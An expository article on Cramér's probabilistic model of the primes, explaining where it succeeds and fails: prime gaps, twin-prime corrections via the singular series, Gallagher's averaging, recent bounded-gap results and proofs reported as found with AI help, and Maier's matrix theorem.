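# Where Cramér's random model of the primes fails, and what the failures teach about heuristic reasoning

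## What does Cramér's model say about the primes, and what does it get right?

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér introduced his random model of the prime numbers in the 1930s. It treats each whole number n as prime with probability 1/log n, independently of every other number. The actual primes are not random, but number theorists use the model to guess facts about them that nobody can yet prove, such as how long a run of numbers can go without a prime. Many of the model's predictions agree with the evidence. Others have been proved wrong, and mathematicians expect more of them to be wrong, because the primes follow rules of arithmetic that the model leaves out.

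### The density of the primes

A prime is a whole number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Primes thin out slowly. There are 25 up to 100, and near a million about one number in fourteen is prime. The function π(x) counts the primes up to x. Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem in 1896, which is that π(x) divided by x/log x tends to 1 as x grows (log is the natural logarithm throughout). A closer approximation to π(x) is the logarithmic integral li(x), which is roughly the sum of 1/log n over all n from 2 to x, so the primes around n have density about 1/log n. Among numbers of up to 1,000 digits, about one in 2,300 is prime, and doubling the number of digits halves the share.

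Carl Friedrich Gauss had guessed this density a century earlier from tables of primes. According to Soundararajan's *The distribution of prime numbers*, Gauss divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and counted how many blocks contained no primes, how many contained one, and so on. These counts depend on how the primes are scattered as well as on their average density, so the prime number theorem does not determine them.

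In *On the order of magnitude of the difference between consecutive prime numbers* (1936), Cramér proposed a way to guess how the primes behave. He imagined an infinite row of urns filled with black and white balls, with a 1/log n chance of drawing white from the nth urn. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and the numbers of the urns that give white balls stand in for the primes. In modern terms, the model is a random set that contains each integer n above 2 independently with probability 1/log n. The formula doesn't give a valid probability for the first two urns (1/log 2 is about 1.44). Cramér left their contents open, which doesn't affect the model's predictions about large numbers.

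The important word in the definition is "independently", which means that learning which other numbers belong to the set does not change the chance that n belongs. To find the chance that several numbers all belong, or that none do, we multiply the individual chances.

### From a random set to a fixed one

In *Could Euler have conjectured the Prime Number Theorem?*, Rubinstein-Salzedo (2018) explains that giving a number a probability of being prime is only a way of describing statistics, since the number is either prime or not. Counts and averages of primes tend to behave like those of random numbers with the same density.

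Cramér built a method from that observation. The sequence of primes is one of the sequences that the urns could produce. Cramér would prove that a property holds almost surely, which means with probability 1, for a sequence drawn from the urns, and then conjecture that the primes have it too.

Cramér warned that a property that holds with probability 1 in the model may still fail for the primes. *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes* (Kourbatov, 2014) quotes him as writing that "we cannot in general conclude that R holds for the particular sequence S", where R is the property and S is the sequence of primes. Every individual infinite sequence, including the primes, has probability 0 of being drawn from the urns, so probability theory alone does not rule out the primes being an exception. Carrying a property over from the model therefore assumes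 that the primes are typical in that respect.

Some of the model's predictions are plainly wrong. The random set almost surely contains infinitely many pairs of neighbours n and n+1, but 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes, because one number in any such pair is even. Rubinstein-Salzedo's rule of thumb is that the random set and the primes agree "unless there is an obvious reason that they don't", and he adds that "one person's obvious reason may be another person's deep result". The rule is vague, but it fairly describes how people have used the model.

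### How far the count strays from its average

Each n belongs to the random set with probability 1/log n, so the expected number of members up to x is close to li(x), in line with the prime number theorem. The model was built to give this average, but the spread around it is a real prediction. If each n is scored 1 when it belongs and 0 when it doesn't, its score has variance (1/log n)(1 − 1/log n). The scores are independent, so their variances add, to roughly x/log x, and the count typically differs from its average by about the square root of this, √(x/log x). Up to a trillion, for example, the average count is about 37.6 billion, and the count in any one random set typically differs from that by about 190,000, or five parts in a million.

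The error is occasionally larger than its typical size, but not by much. In *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) show that it is almost surely at most of order x^(1/2+ε) for any ε > 0. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. Cramér had already found the exact size of the largest errors in the model, √(2x log log x / log x). Real primes depart from the model at this finer level, but the exponent 1/2 matters most. Banks and colleagues note that the same x^(1/2+ε) bound for the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis (RH).

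RH concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and which extends naturally to complex values of s. Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and all its other zeros have real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that these other zeros all have real part exactly 1/2. An exact formula of Riemann's expresses a weighted count of the primes up to x as x minus a sum of terms x^ρ/ρ, one for each such zero ρ. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like x^β. If every β is 1/2, the waves together amount to √x times some logarithms. The zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2, so a zero off that line would have a partner with β above 1/2, and the count of primes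 would then stray much further than Cramér's model allows. Pintz (2007) makes the same point in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, noting that if RH were false, the model would be wrong about the count.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) extends this result to primes in remainder classes, such as the primes that end in 7. It concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but have repeating weights instead of 1s as numerators. Under GRH, their zeros in the strip between 0 and 1 lie on the same line as the zeta function's. This implies that, for any fixed divisor q, the primes split evenly among the remainders that share no factor with q, again with errors of roughly square-root size.

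Both hypotheses are now theorems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of RH, and of GRH for Dirichlet L-functions, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every inference. A day later the communities around Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof of RH in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is RH, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed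 GRH for all Dirichlet L-functions. He uses "GRH" for those functions only, though some authors use the name for wider families.

Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it did. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewrite of the proof in about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein also checked. Results about the primes that number theorists used to state "assuming RH", or "assuming GRH" for Dirichlet L-functions, now hold unconditionally.

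This would be the model's most impressive success. A few lines of probability give the square-root bound for the coins, but for the primes the bound is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unproved since 1859. Even if it holds, it is weaker evidence for independence than it looks, because the waves in Riemann's formula would also produce errors of about √x, and they are not random. Agreement on the exponent would show that the primes are about as orderly as coin flips in their overall count, but not whether they resemble coin flips from one number to the next.

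### Gaps of ordinary length

The average gap between primes near x is log x, so it is natural to examine intervals of length λ log x, for some fixed λ. Such an interval contains λ members of the random set on average. The model excludes each number independently with probability 1 − 1/log x, so the interval contains no members with probability (1 − 1/log x)^(λ log x), which tends to e^(−λ) as x grows.

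There are about (λ log x)^k / k! ways to choose k numbers from the stretch. For each choice, the chance that all k belong is (1/log x)^k, and the chance that none of the rest do is again close to e^(−λ). When these are multiplied, the logarithms cancel, so the chance of exactly k members is about λ^k e^(−λ) / k!. This is the Poisson distribution, which also describes the number of radioactive decays in a second. For stretches as long as the average gap (λ = 1), it gives no prime in 37% of cases, one prime in another 37%, two in 18% and more than two in 8%.

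The same calculation, started at a member of the set, gives the distribution of gaps. The next member is more than λ log x away with probability e^(−λ). Since the average gap is log x, about 13.5% of gaps should be more than twice the average, and about one in 150 should be more than five times the average.

Nobody has proved this law for the primes, but mathematicians have proved two consequences that Soundararajan lists. Erik Westzynthius proved that some gaps are arbitrarily large relative to the average, and Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved that some are arbitrarily small. The best reason to believe the full law is Patrick Gallagher's argument from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, a formula for how often a given pattern of numbers is all prime. The formula multiplies the prediction of Cramér's model by a correction factor that accounts for divisibility by small primes.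 This factor can change the prediction for an individual pattern a lot, and for n and n+1 it reduces the predicted count to zero. Gallagher showed that the factors average out to 1 over all patterns of a given size within a long window. The count of primes in a short stretch depends only on that average, so the model can be right about the gaps even though it is wrong about almost every pattern.

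The averaging argument works only over a limited range. In *Primes in short intervals*, Montgomery and Soundararajan find that prime counts in intervals of length around log x follow a Poisson distribution, as the model predicts, but give evidence that counts in much longer intervals behave differently.

### The longest gaps

Cramér built the model to study the longest gaps between primes. The chance that k consecutive numbers starting at n all stay out of the random set is about e^(−k/log n), as before. For a run of length c log² n, where log² n means the square of log n, the chance becomes e^(−c log n), which equals n^(−c).

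Up to x there are about x places where a run could start, so the expected number of runs of length c log² x is about x^(1−c). As x increases, this number grows if c is below 1 and shrinks toward zero if c is above 1. At x = 10^18, it is about 60 for c = 0.9 and less than 0.02 for c = 1.1. The longest gap should therefore be close to log² x, which at 10^18 is about 1,700.

The Borel–Cantelli lemma turns this into a statement that holds almost surely. If the probabilities of an infinite sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, which would be infinite if there were a positive probability that infinitely many happened. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

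Ford (2020), in *Prime gaps, probabilistic models, etc*, applies this to the gaps by summing n^(−c), the approximate chance that the random set misses all of the c log² n numbers after n. When c is above 1, the sum over all n is finite, so the random set almost surely has only finitely many gaps longer than c log² n. When c is below 1, the sum is infinite. Overlapping runs are not independent, but keeping only runs that don't overlap thins the list by a factor of about log² n and still leaves the sum infinite, so there are almost surely infinitely many such gaps. Cramér suggested only that "some similar relation may hold" for the primes. Daniel Shanks later conjectured something stronger, that the longest gap up to x stays close to log² x for every large x. Banks and colleagues point out that the random set has this property too.

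The proven bound on prime gaps is much weaker than the model's prediction. Cramér showed that RH implies gaps below x are at most of order √x log x. That bound now holds unconditionally, and it improves on x^0.525, which Roger Baker, Glyn Harman and Pintz had proved without RH. At 10^18 it still allows gaps of tens of billions, if we ignore the constant factor.

The record gap, measured against log² p, is the gap of 1,132 that follows the prime p = 1,693,182,318,746,371. The logarithm of p is about 35.07 and its square about 1,230, so the ratio is 0.9206. The gap is about 32.3 times the average gap near p, and the model gives a gap at least that long a probability of about e^(−32.3), or one in a hundred trillion. There are some 50 trillion primes up to that point, so the expected number of gaps this long is below one half. The gap therefore came a little earlier than the model predicts, but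 not early enough to be very surprising.

A gap shorter than log² p can still come earlier than the model predicts, because log² x is the limiting formula and the model's largest gaps approach it slowly. At this height, setting the expected number of gaps equal to 1 gives a length near 1,100, while log² p is about 1,230. In the table of record gaps in *Primes in short intervals* (Granville and Lumley, 2020), the ratio of gap length to log² p rises from 0.63 at the prime 113 to the record of 0.92. Kourbatov reports that in a search up to 4 × 10^18, every gap was shorter than log² p except those after 2, 3 and 7.

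These figures are consistent with Cramér's conjecture but are only a weak test of it. Kourbatov considers the conjecture likely to be true. Granville and Lumley expect the ratio to exceed 1 eventually, because Cramér's model leaves out the effect of small divisors, but they concede that the data do not really support either view.

For about fifty years, number theorists knew that Cramér's model was wrong about patterns such as n and n+1 both being prime, but they trusted it on broader matters, such as how many primes a longer interval contains. They had no obvious reason to doubt it there. Then in 1985, as Pintz relates, Helmut Maier proved that the model gives wrong answers to that kind of question too.

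## What does the model miss about divisibility by small primes?

Cramér's model fails most plainly for consecutive integers. Both n and n+1 belong to the random set with probability about 1/log² n, so the set has about x/log² x such pairs up to x, as Jha (2026) notes in *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for Primes in Short Intervals*. Summing these probabilities gives about 333,500 pairs up to 10^8, whereas the primes have only one such pair, 2 and 3.

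No prime larger than 2 is even, no prime larger than 3 is a multiple of 3, and no prime larger than 5 is a multiple of 5. In general, primes larger than a given prime p never leave remainder 0 when divided by p, whereas members of Cramér's random set leave all p remainders equally often. Avoiding multiples of small primes rules out some patterns of primes and makes others more common than the model predicts.

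### Correcting the count of twin primes

Twin primes are pairs n and n+2 that are both prime, such as 11 and 13. Cramér's model gives practically the same count for them as for pairs n and n+1, because it treats whether each number is prime as independent of the others. To correct the estimate, we can compare two frequencies for each small prime p. The correction is the frequency with which p divides neither n nor n+2, divided by what that frequency would be if the two numbers had unrelated remainders. We need a ratio because the density 1/log n already accounts for primes having no small divisors. It leaves out only the connection between the divisors of n and those of n+2.

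The numbers n and n+2 are either both odd or both even, so both are odd half the time. If their remainders on division by 2 were unrelated, both would be odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate has to double to correct for p = 2.

If the remainders of n and n+2 on division by 3 were independent, the chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The true chance is 1/3, because n is a multiple of 3 when it leaves remainder 0, and n+2 is a multiple of 3 when n leaves remainder 1, so neither is a multiple only when n leaves remainder 2. Dividing 1/3 by 4/9 gives a correction factor of 3/4. For p = 5, the true chance is 3/5 and independence would give 16/25, so the factor is 15/16. For p = 7, the chances are 5/7 and 36/49, and the factor is 35/36.

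For any odd prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)². These factors approach 1 quickly. The running product is 2 after the prime 2, 1.5 after 3, 1.406 after 5 and 1.367 after 7, and it converges to 1.3203236, the value given in Brent's *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (2014). Twin primes should therefore be about 32% more common than they would be if each number's primality were decided by an independent coin flip.

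Multiplying the factors together is legitimate for any fixed list of primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and so on are independent of one another when n runs through a full cycle of all of them. The unproved step is to assume that, once we have allowed for every p, nothing else connects the primality of n with that of n+2. The counts support this assumption well:

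| Bound x | Estimate from independence | Corrected estimate | Actual twin pairs | Actual ÷ independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 162 | 214 | 205 | 1.264 |
| 10^6 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 | 1.308 |
| 10^8 | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 | 1.3202 |
| 10^10 | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 | 1.3204 |

The estimate that assumes independence gives almost 107,000 too few twin primes up to 10^8. Chance cannot explain the shortfall, because the number of such pairs in a random set typically differs from its average by only about 600. The estimate corrected for divisibility by small primes is off by 56.

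Brent ran a related check in which each twin pair p, p+2 is weighted by log p × log(p+2). This weighting compensates for primes becoming rarer, so the total up to x should be close to 1.32x. At x = 10^8, the total was within about 0.02% of that value.

### The singular series

A pattern is a finite set of shifts h₁, …, h_k, such as 0 and 2 for the twin primes. In 1923, thirteen years before Cramér published his model, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured a formula that gives, for any pattern, how often n+h₁, …, n+h_k are all prime.

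For each prime p, let ν(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. For p to divide none of the k numbers, n has to avoid ν(p) of the p possible remainders, which happens with probability 1 − ν(p)/p. Unrelated remainders would give (1 − 1/p)^k. The correction at p is therefore

(1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k.

Number theorists call the product of these factors over all primes the singular series of the pattern, a "series" because Hardy and Littlewood first obtained it as an infinite sum. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is that the number of n up to x for which the whole pattern is prime is close to the singular series times the sum of 1/log^k n over n up to x, with the ratio of the two tending to 1 when the singular series is not zero. The random set almost surely obeys the same formula with 1 in place of the singular series.

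The singular series can be zero, as it is for the shifts 0, 2 and 4. These leave all three possible remainders on division by 3 (0, 2 and 1), so one of n, n+2 and n+4 is always a multiple of 3. Cramér's model predicts about 19,400 prime triples n, n+2, n+4 up to 10^8, but the only one is 3, 5, 7.

Changing the last shift from 4 to 6 removes the obstruction. The shifts 0, 2 and 6 leave only the remainders 0 and 2 on division by 3, and no other prime blocks the pattern. Its singular series is about 2.86. Granville and Lumley use the standard term "admissible" for a set of integers that misses at least one remainder modulo every prime. Every admissible pattern has a positive singular series, so if the conjecture is right, each one occurs infinitely often among the primes.

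For pairs of numbers, the singular series depends on which primes divide the difference. Compare n, n+6 with n, n+2. The factor at 2 is the same, and so are the factors at 5, 7 and every larger prime. At 3 they differ, because n and n+6 leave the same remainder. They both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 2/3, not 1/3, so the factor is 3/2 where the twin primes had 3/4. The singular series is thus 2.64, twice the value for twin primes, and there should be about 880,700 pairs of primes that differ by 6 up to 10^8. (Other primes may lie between them, as 7 lies between 5 and 11.)

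Each odd prime p that divides an even difference multiplies the twin-prime value by (p − 1)/(p − 2). A difference of 30 gives 3.52, a difference of 210 gives 4.23, and differences with enough small prime factors push the value as high as we like. Odd differences give zero, because one of the two numbers is even. So the singular series of a pair is either 0 or at least 1.32. Cramér's model would be right only if the value were 1, so if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds, the model is wrong about every difference.

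### Why the errors cancel

Gallagher proved in 1976 that the singular series averages 1 over all patterns of a given size in a long window, so the model can still be right about the number of primes in a short interval.

For pairs, we can see the cancellation at each prime separately. At p = 2, the factor is 2 for even differences and 0 for odd ones, and these are equally common, so the average is 1. At p = 3, the factor is 3/2 for the third of differences that are multiples of 3 and 3/4 for the other two thirds, so the average is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

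Larger patterns work in the same way. If we fix p and pick k shifts at random from a long window, the numbers n+h₁, …, n+h_k leave almost independent remainders on division by p, so the chance that p divides none of them is about (1 − 1/p)^k. The remainders in a particular pattern depend on one another, but choosing the pattern at random removes nearly all of that dependence. Combining all the primes is harder, because the window is too short to contain a full cycle of remainders for every prime at once, but Gallagher showed that the large primes make too little difference to matter.

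The average settles down quickly. Over the differences from 1 to 6 the singular series averages 0.88, and over those from 1 to 30 it averages 0.97. (The remaining shortfall fades as the window grows, although it affects which remainders consecutive primes prefer.)

The Poisson counts follow from this average. A window of length λ log x at a random place up to x contains λ primes on average. It also contains about (λ log x)²/2 pairs of positions. By the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, both positions in a given pair are prime with a frequency of about the pair's singular series divided by log² x. Since the singular series averages 1, the window contains λ²/2 pairs of primes on average. The same argument gives λ^k/k! for sets of k primes.

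These averages determine the chance that a window contains no primes. For each window, we start from 1, subtract the number of primes, add the number of pairs of primes, subtract the number of triples, and so on. This sum is 1 if the window contains no primes and 0 otherwise, so its average over all windows is the chance that a window contains none. That average is 1 − λ + λ²/2 − λ³/6 + …, which equals e^(−λ), the same as in Cramér's model. A similar sum gives the chance of exactly k primes.

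This part of Gallagher's result is conditional on a uniform version of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. The window gets longer as x grows, so the conjecture's error has to be small for all patterns of a given size in the window at once. Nobody has proved the conjecture for even one admissible pattern of two or more numbers.

The agreement does not extend to gaps of a single size, where excesses and shortages cannot cancel. The model predicts that gaps of 5, 6 and 7 are almost equally common, but every gap between consecutive primes is even after the one between 2 and 3. Jha derives the breakdown in longer windows from a strong enough form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

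### What mathematicians have proved

The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, was still open in October 2026. It is much weaker than the Hardy–Littlewood formula, which also predicts how many such pairs there are up to x. But Enrico Bombieri and Harold Davenport proved in 1966 that, for large x, the number of pairs up to x is at most about four times what the formula predicts.

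The main progress has been on a relaxed version of the problem, which asks for the smallest number H such that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most H apart. The twin prime conjecture is that H = 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang gave the first proof that H is finite, showing that it is at most 70 million. James Maynard soon reduced this bound to 600, and the online collaboration Polymath reduced it to 246 in 2014.

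Stadlmann (2026) lowered that record to 240 at the end of August in *Bounded gaps between primes*. She offered the small improvement as a proof of concept for a method she thought could go further. Within days, Charton, Hong and colleagues built on her work to reach 212 in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*.

Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, announced a bound of 186, which he had found with an internal version of the company's model GPT-6 Astra. In an interview with China Science Daily (韩, 2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*), Su said that the work began on 15 August and that the last step, from 188 to 186, took the most effort. On 4 September, Sharifi (2026) lowered the bound to 182 in *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182*, posting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had produced from his prompts.

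The modern proofs start from an admissible pattern and share a set-up, which Lewulis (2026) describes in *Clusters of primes revisited*. Each n between x and 2x gets a non-negative weight, chosen to be large when the numbers in the pattern starting at n are good candidates for primes. If the weighted average number of primes in the pattern exceeds 1, at least one n gives two or more primes. When this works for arbitrarily large x, infinitely many pairs of primes lie no further apart than the ends of the pattern.

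Sharifi's proof uses a pattern of 39 numbers. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, all 39 are prime infinitely often. The proof guarantees only that at least two are, without identifying which two, so no one has proved that any specific difference recurs forever. For three primes, the proved result is even further from the conjecture. If the conjecture is right, n, n+2 and n+6 are all prime infinitely often, but the best bound Lewulis reports on the span of three consecutive primes is 20,370.

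Better estimates of how primes spread among remainders would lower these bounds. A proof of GRH would help little, because the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 already gives roughly the same information on average over divisors. The generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture covers much larger divisors. Polymath showed that it would lower the bound to 6, because it implies that at least two of n, n+2 and n+6 are prime for infinitely many n.

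Getting from 6 to 2 requires a different kind of idea. Sieve methods use information about how often small numbers divide the members of a set. That information alone cannot distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors, which include the primes, from numbers with an even number. Number theorists call this the parity barrier. Su told Han that finer numerical optimisation would not overcome it and that the twin prime conjecture remained far off.

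## What did Maier prove about primes in short intervals?

Number theorists had trusted Cramér's model to estimate the number of primes between x and x + y because they expected the effects of small primes to cancel out, as in Gallagher's argument. In 1985, Maier proved that, however large x is, some intervals beyond it contain a fixed percentage more primes than the model predicts, and others a fixed percentage fewer.

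### What the model predicts for every interval

Maier's intervals run from x to x + (log x)^λ, for a fixed exponent λ. At x = 10^18, log x is about 41.4, so the interval for λ = 3 contains about 71,000 numbers. Primes near x have density 1/log x, so the expected number in the interval is (log x)^(λ−1), or about 1,718 in this example.

In Cramér's model, as Soundararajan explains, the count in an interval much longer than log x is approximately normal, with mean and variance equal to this expected number. In the example, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,718, or about 41, which is 2.4% of the mean. This percentage shrinks as x grows, so the count in a typical interval gets proportionally closer to the expected number.

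A prediction about every interval must also cover the worst cases. If μ is the mean count and δ is a small positive number, the chance that the count differs from μ by more than δμ is roughly e^(−δ²μ/2). When λ is above 2, μ grows faster than log x, so δ²μ/2 eventually exceeds 2 log x and the chance drops below 1/x². The sum of 1/x² over all x is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the random set almost surely has only finitely many intervals whose count is off by more than δμ. The model therefore predicts that the ratio of the actual count to (log x)^(λ−1) tends to 1 across all intervals as x grows.

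The argument fails at λ = 2 because the mean is only log x, so the chance of a bad interval is a small negative power of x and the sum can be infinite. The model's longest gaps appear at this length, so some intervals contain no members of the random set. For longer intervals, Granville states in *Sums of Multiplicative Functions* that if y is at least 10 log² x, the count in every interval of length y almost surely differs from its mean by at most a constant times √y.

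In 1943 Atle Selberg came close to proving the model's prediction for the primes. Assuming RH, he showed that the number of primes between x and x + y is close to y/log x for almost all x, provided that y grows faster than log² x. "Almost all" means that for any fixed margin of error, the share of starting points up to X that violate it tends to 0 as X grows. Rubinstein and Sutherland have checked a proof of RH, so Selberg's result no longer depends on an assumption. RH alone gives the right count in every interval only when the interval is somewhat longer than √x, far longer than any power of log x.

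Selberg's theorem starts at the same interval length, log² x, as the prediction from Cramér's model. It was therefore natural to suppose that its conclusion held in all cases, and that the restriction to "almost all" came from a weakness in the method. Granville recalls that most researchers believed this, including those who had no faith in the probabilistic model.

### The theorem

Vaughan (2023), in *Math 571 Maier's Theorem*, states the result for every fixed λ above 1. The expected number of primes between x and x + (log x)^λ is (log x)^(λ−1). There is some δ > 0, depending on λ but not on x, such that the actual number is more than 1 + δ times the expected number for arbitrarily large x, and less than 1 − δ times the expected number for other arbitrarily large x.

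For λ up to 2, Maier's theorem does not conflict with Cramér's model, which also produces large swings in such short intervals. For λ above 2, it contradicts the model. The proof needs no unproved conjecture, unlike the case against the model on twin primes. Pintz calls the theorem the first non-trivial contradiction between the model and the primes.

### A small matrix modulo 30

Maier's proof arranges numbers in a rectangular table, and a version built on 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 shows how it works. Any prime above 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30: 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29. On average, 7 × 8/30 ≈ 1.87 of every seven consecutive numbers leave one of these remainders, but three of the seven numbers from 7 to 13 do (7, 11 and 13).

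Adding a multiple of 30 does not change a number's remainder, so every shifted copy of this window also has three places where a prime can occur. Here are the ten copies between 300 and 600, with the primes in bold:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **307** | 308 | 309 | 310 | **311** | 312 | **313** |
| **337** | 338 | 339 | 340 | 341 | 342 | 343 |
| **367** | 368 | 369 | 370 | 371 | 372 | **373** |
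| **397** | 398 | 399 | 400 | **401** | 402 | 403 |
| 427 | 428 | 429 | 430 | **431** | 432 | **433** |
| **457** | 458 | 459 | 460 | **461** | 462 | **463** |
| **487** | 488 | 489 | 490 | **491** | 492 | 493 |
| 517 | 518 | 519 | 520 | **521** | 522 | **523** |
| **547** | 548 | 549 | 550 | 551 | 552 | 553 |
| **577** | 578 | 579 | 580 | 581 | 582 | 583 |

Four of the columns contain no primes, because 2, 3 or 5 divides every number in them. The other three contain 8, 6 and 5 primes, which makes 19.

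There are 47 primes between 300 and 600, so 70 numbers chosen without regard to remainders would include about 11 of them. If the 47 primes were shared equally among the eight permitted remainders, three columns would hold 17.6, or 1.6 times as many. This factor is 3 divided by 1.87, so we can calculate it from the remainders in the window without testing any number for primality.

Other windows have too few primes. The numbers from 2 to 8 include only one permitted remainder, 7, so their shifted copies contain about half as many primes as the naive estimate gives.

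The table also lets us get from an average to a particular interval. The average row contains 1.9 primes, so at least one row must contain 1.9 or more, and we don't need to know which one.

This small example is not evidence against Cramér's model over long intervals, because its rows are only seven numbers long however large the numbers in them become. Lengthening the rows while keeping the modulus at 30 would not help, because a row of three million numbers runs through the cycle of remainders 100,000 times, and an excess of one or two permitted places would be negligible. Maier preserved the imbalance by making the modulus grow along with the rows, so that a row always covers only a tiny part of one cycle.

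### Maier's matrix

Let P be the primorial of z, the product of all primes up to z. Its natural logarithm is close to z, so P is roughly e^z. Each row of Maier's matrix starts just after a multiple of P and contains y numbers, where y = z^u for a fixed u above 1. For r = R, R + 1, …, 2R − 1, row r is

rP + 1, rP + 2, …, rP + y.

Suppose R = P². The entries are then about P³ in size, so log x is about 3z and the row length z^u is (log x)^u up to a constant factor. When z is large, a tiny change in u compensates for this factor, so the rows can have exactly the length Maier's theorem requires, with u as close to λ as we like.

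Column j contains the numbers rP + j. If j shares a prime factor with P, that prime divides every entry in the column, so the column contains no primes. If j shares no factor with P, the column is an arithmetic progression with difference P, and all such progressions should contain about the same number of primes. Let φ(P) be the number of remainders on division by P that share no factor with P. There are about RP/log(RP) primes between RP and 2RP, so a permitted column contains about

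RP / (φ(P) log(RP))

of them.

It remains to count the permitted columns. These are the numbers from 1 to y with no prime factor up to z, and there are about ω(u) y/log z of them, where ω is a function that Alexander Buchstab studied in 1937. Multiplying the number of columns by the number of primes in each, and dividing by the R rows, gives the average number of primes in a row:

ω(u) × (y/log z) × (P/φ(P)) × 1/log(RP).

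The ratio φ(P)/P is the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes up to z. Franz Mertens showed in the nineteenth century that this product is close to e^(−γ)/log z, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.5772…. The two factors of log z cancel, and the average row contains about

e^γ ω(u) × y/log(RP)

primes. The naive estimate is y/log(RP), so the average row is off by the factor e^γ ω(u). At least one row is off by this factor or more in the same direction. When the factor is above 1, the matrix contains an interval with too many primes, and when it is below 1, an interval with too few.

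The hard part of the proof is showing that the permitted columns contain nearly equal numbers of primes. GRH implies this for moduli up to nearly the square root of the numbers involved. In a matrix with R = P², the modulus is only about the cube root of those numbers, so GRH covers this case.

Maier could not assume GRH, so he used Gallagher's 1970 theorem, which works when R is a large fixed power of P, unless a Dirichlet L-function modulo P has an exceptional zero. Such a zero would be real and extremely close to 1, and it would shift primes from half of the permitted columns to the other half. Edmund Landau had shown in 1918 that exceptional zeros must be scarce, so Maier could choose an infinite sequence of values of z that avoid them. If GRH is true, exceptional zeros do not exist and R = P² works for every large z.

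### Why the factor swings around 1

Divisibility by different small primes is independent over a full cycle of P numbers, so the share with no prime factor up to z is φ(P)/P, or about 0.5615/log z. A row of length z^u is far too short for this independence to hold, so its share can differ. If the numbers from 1 to y had the same share as a full cycle, ω(u) would be 0.5615 and Maier's factor would be exactly 1.

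The discrepancy is clearest when u = 2. Every composite number up to z² has a prime factor no larger than z, so the only numbers up to z² that survive are 1 and the primes between z and z². By the prime number theorem, there are about z²/log(z²) = 0.5 × z²/log z of them. So ω(2) = 0.5, while the average over a full cycle would give 0.5615. The factor e^γ ω(2) is 1.781 × 0.5 = 0.8905, a shortage of almost 11%.

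The same reasoning gives ω(u) = 1/u for all u from 1 to 2. When u passes 2, products of two primes above z also begin to survive, and they add a second term. From u = 2 to u = 3, the formula is

ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u.

ω(u) rises from 0.5 at u = 2 to a maximum of 0.5671 at u = 2.763, where (u − 1) log(u − 1) = 1. Maier's factor there is 1.010. Granville and Lumley give 1.015 because they round ω to 0.57 before multiplying. Beyond u = 3, products of three primes must also be counted, then products of four, and there is no simple formula.

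There is still a simple rule for how ω changes. Every survivor has a smallest prime factor p. If we divide the survivor by p, we get a number up to y/p with no prime factor below p. Since log(y/p)/log p is one less than log y/log p, this links the count of survivors at u to counts at values no larger than u − 1. For u above 2, the resulting equation is

u ω′(u) = ω(u − 1) − ω(u),

where ω′ is the slope. If ω is lower than it was one unit earlier, it is rising, and if it is higher, it is falling. It always moves towards its earlier value, so it can never leave the range it covered over the previous unit. The division by u makes it respond more slowly as u grows.

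ω settles down to e^(−γ), but it keeps crossing that value on the way. Vaughan gives a proof of this by Nicolaas de Bruijn. For any t of at least 2, de Bruijn found positive weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of ω between t − 1 and t is exactly e^(−γ). Since ω is not constant there, it must lie above e^(−γ) at some points of the interval and below it at others. Maier's factor therefore takes values on both sides of 1 within every unit of u:

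| u | ω(u) | Maier's factor e^γ ω(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5000 | 0.8905 |
| 2.25 | 0.5436 | 0.9682 |
| 2.5 | 0.5622 | 1.0013 |
| 2.76 | 0.5671 | 1.0101 |
| 3 | 0.5644 | 1.0052 |
| 3.47 | 0.5608 | 0.9989 |
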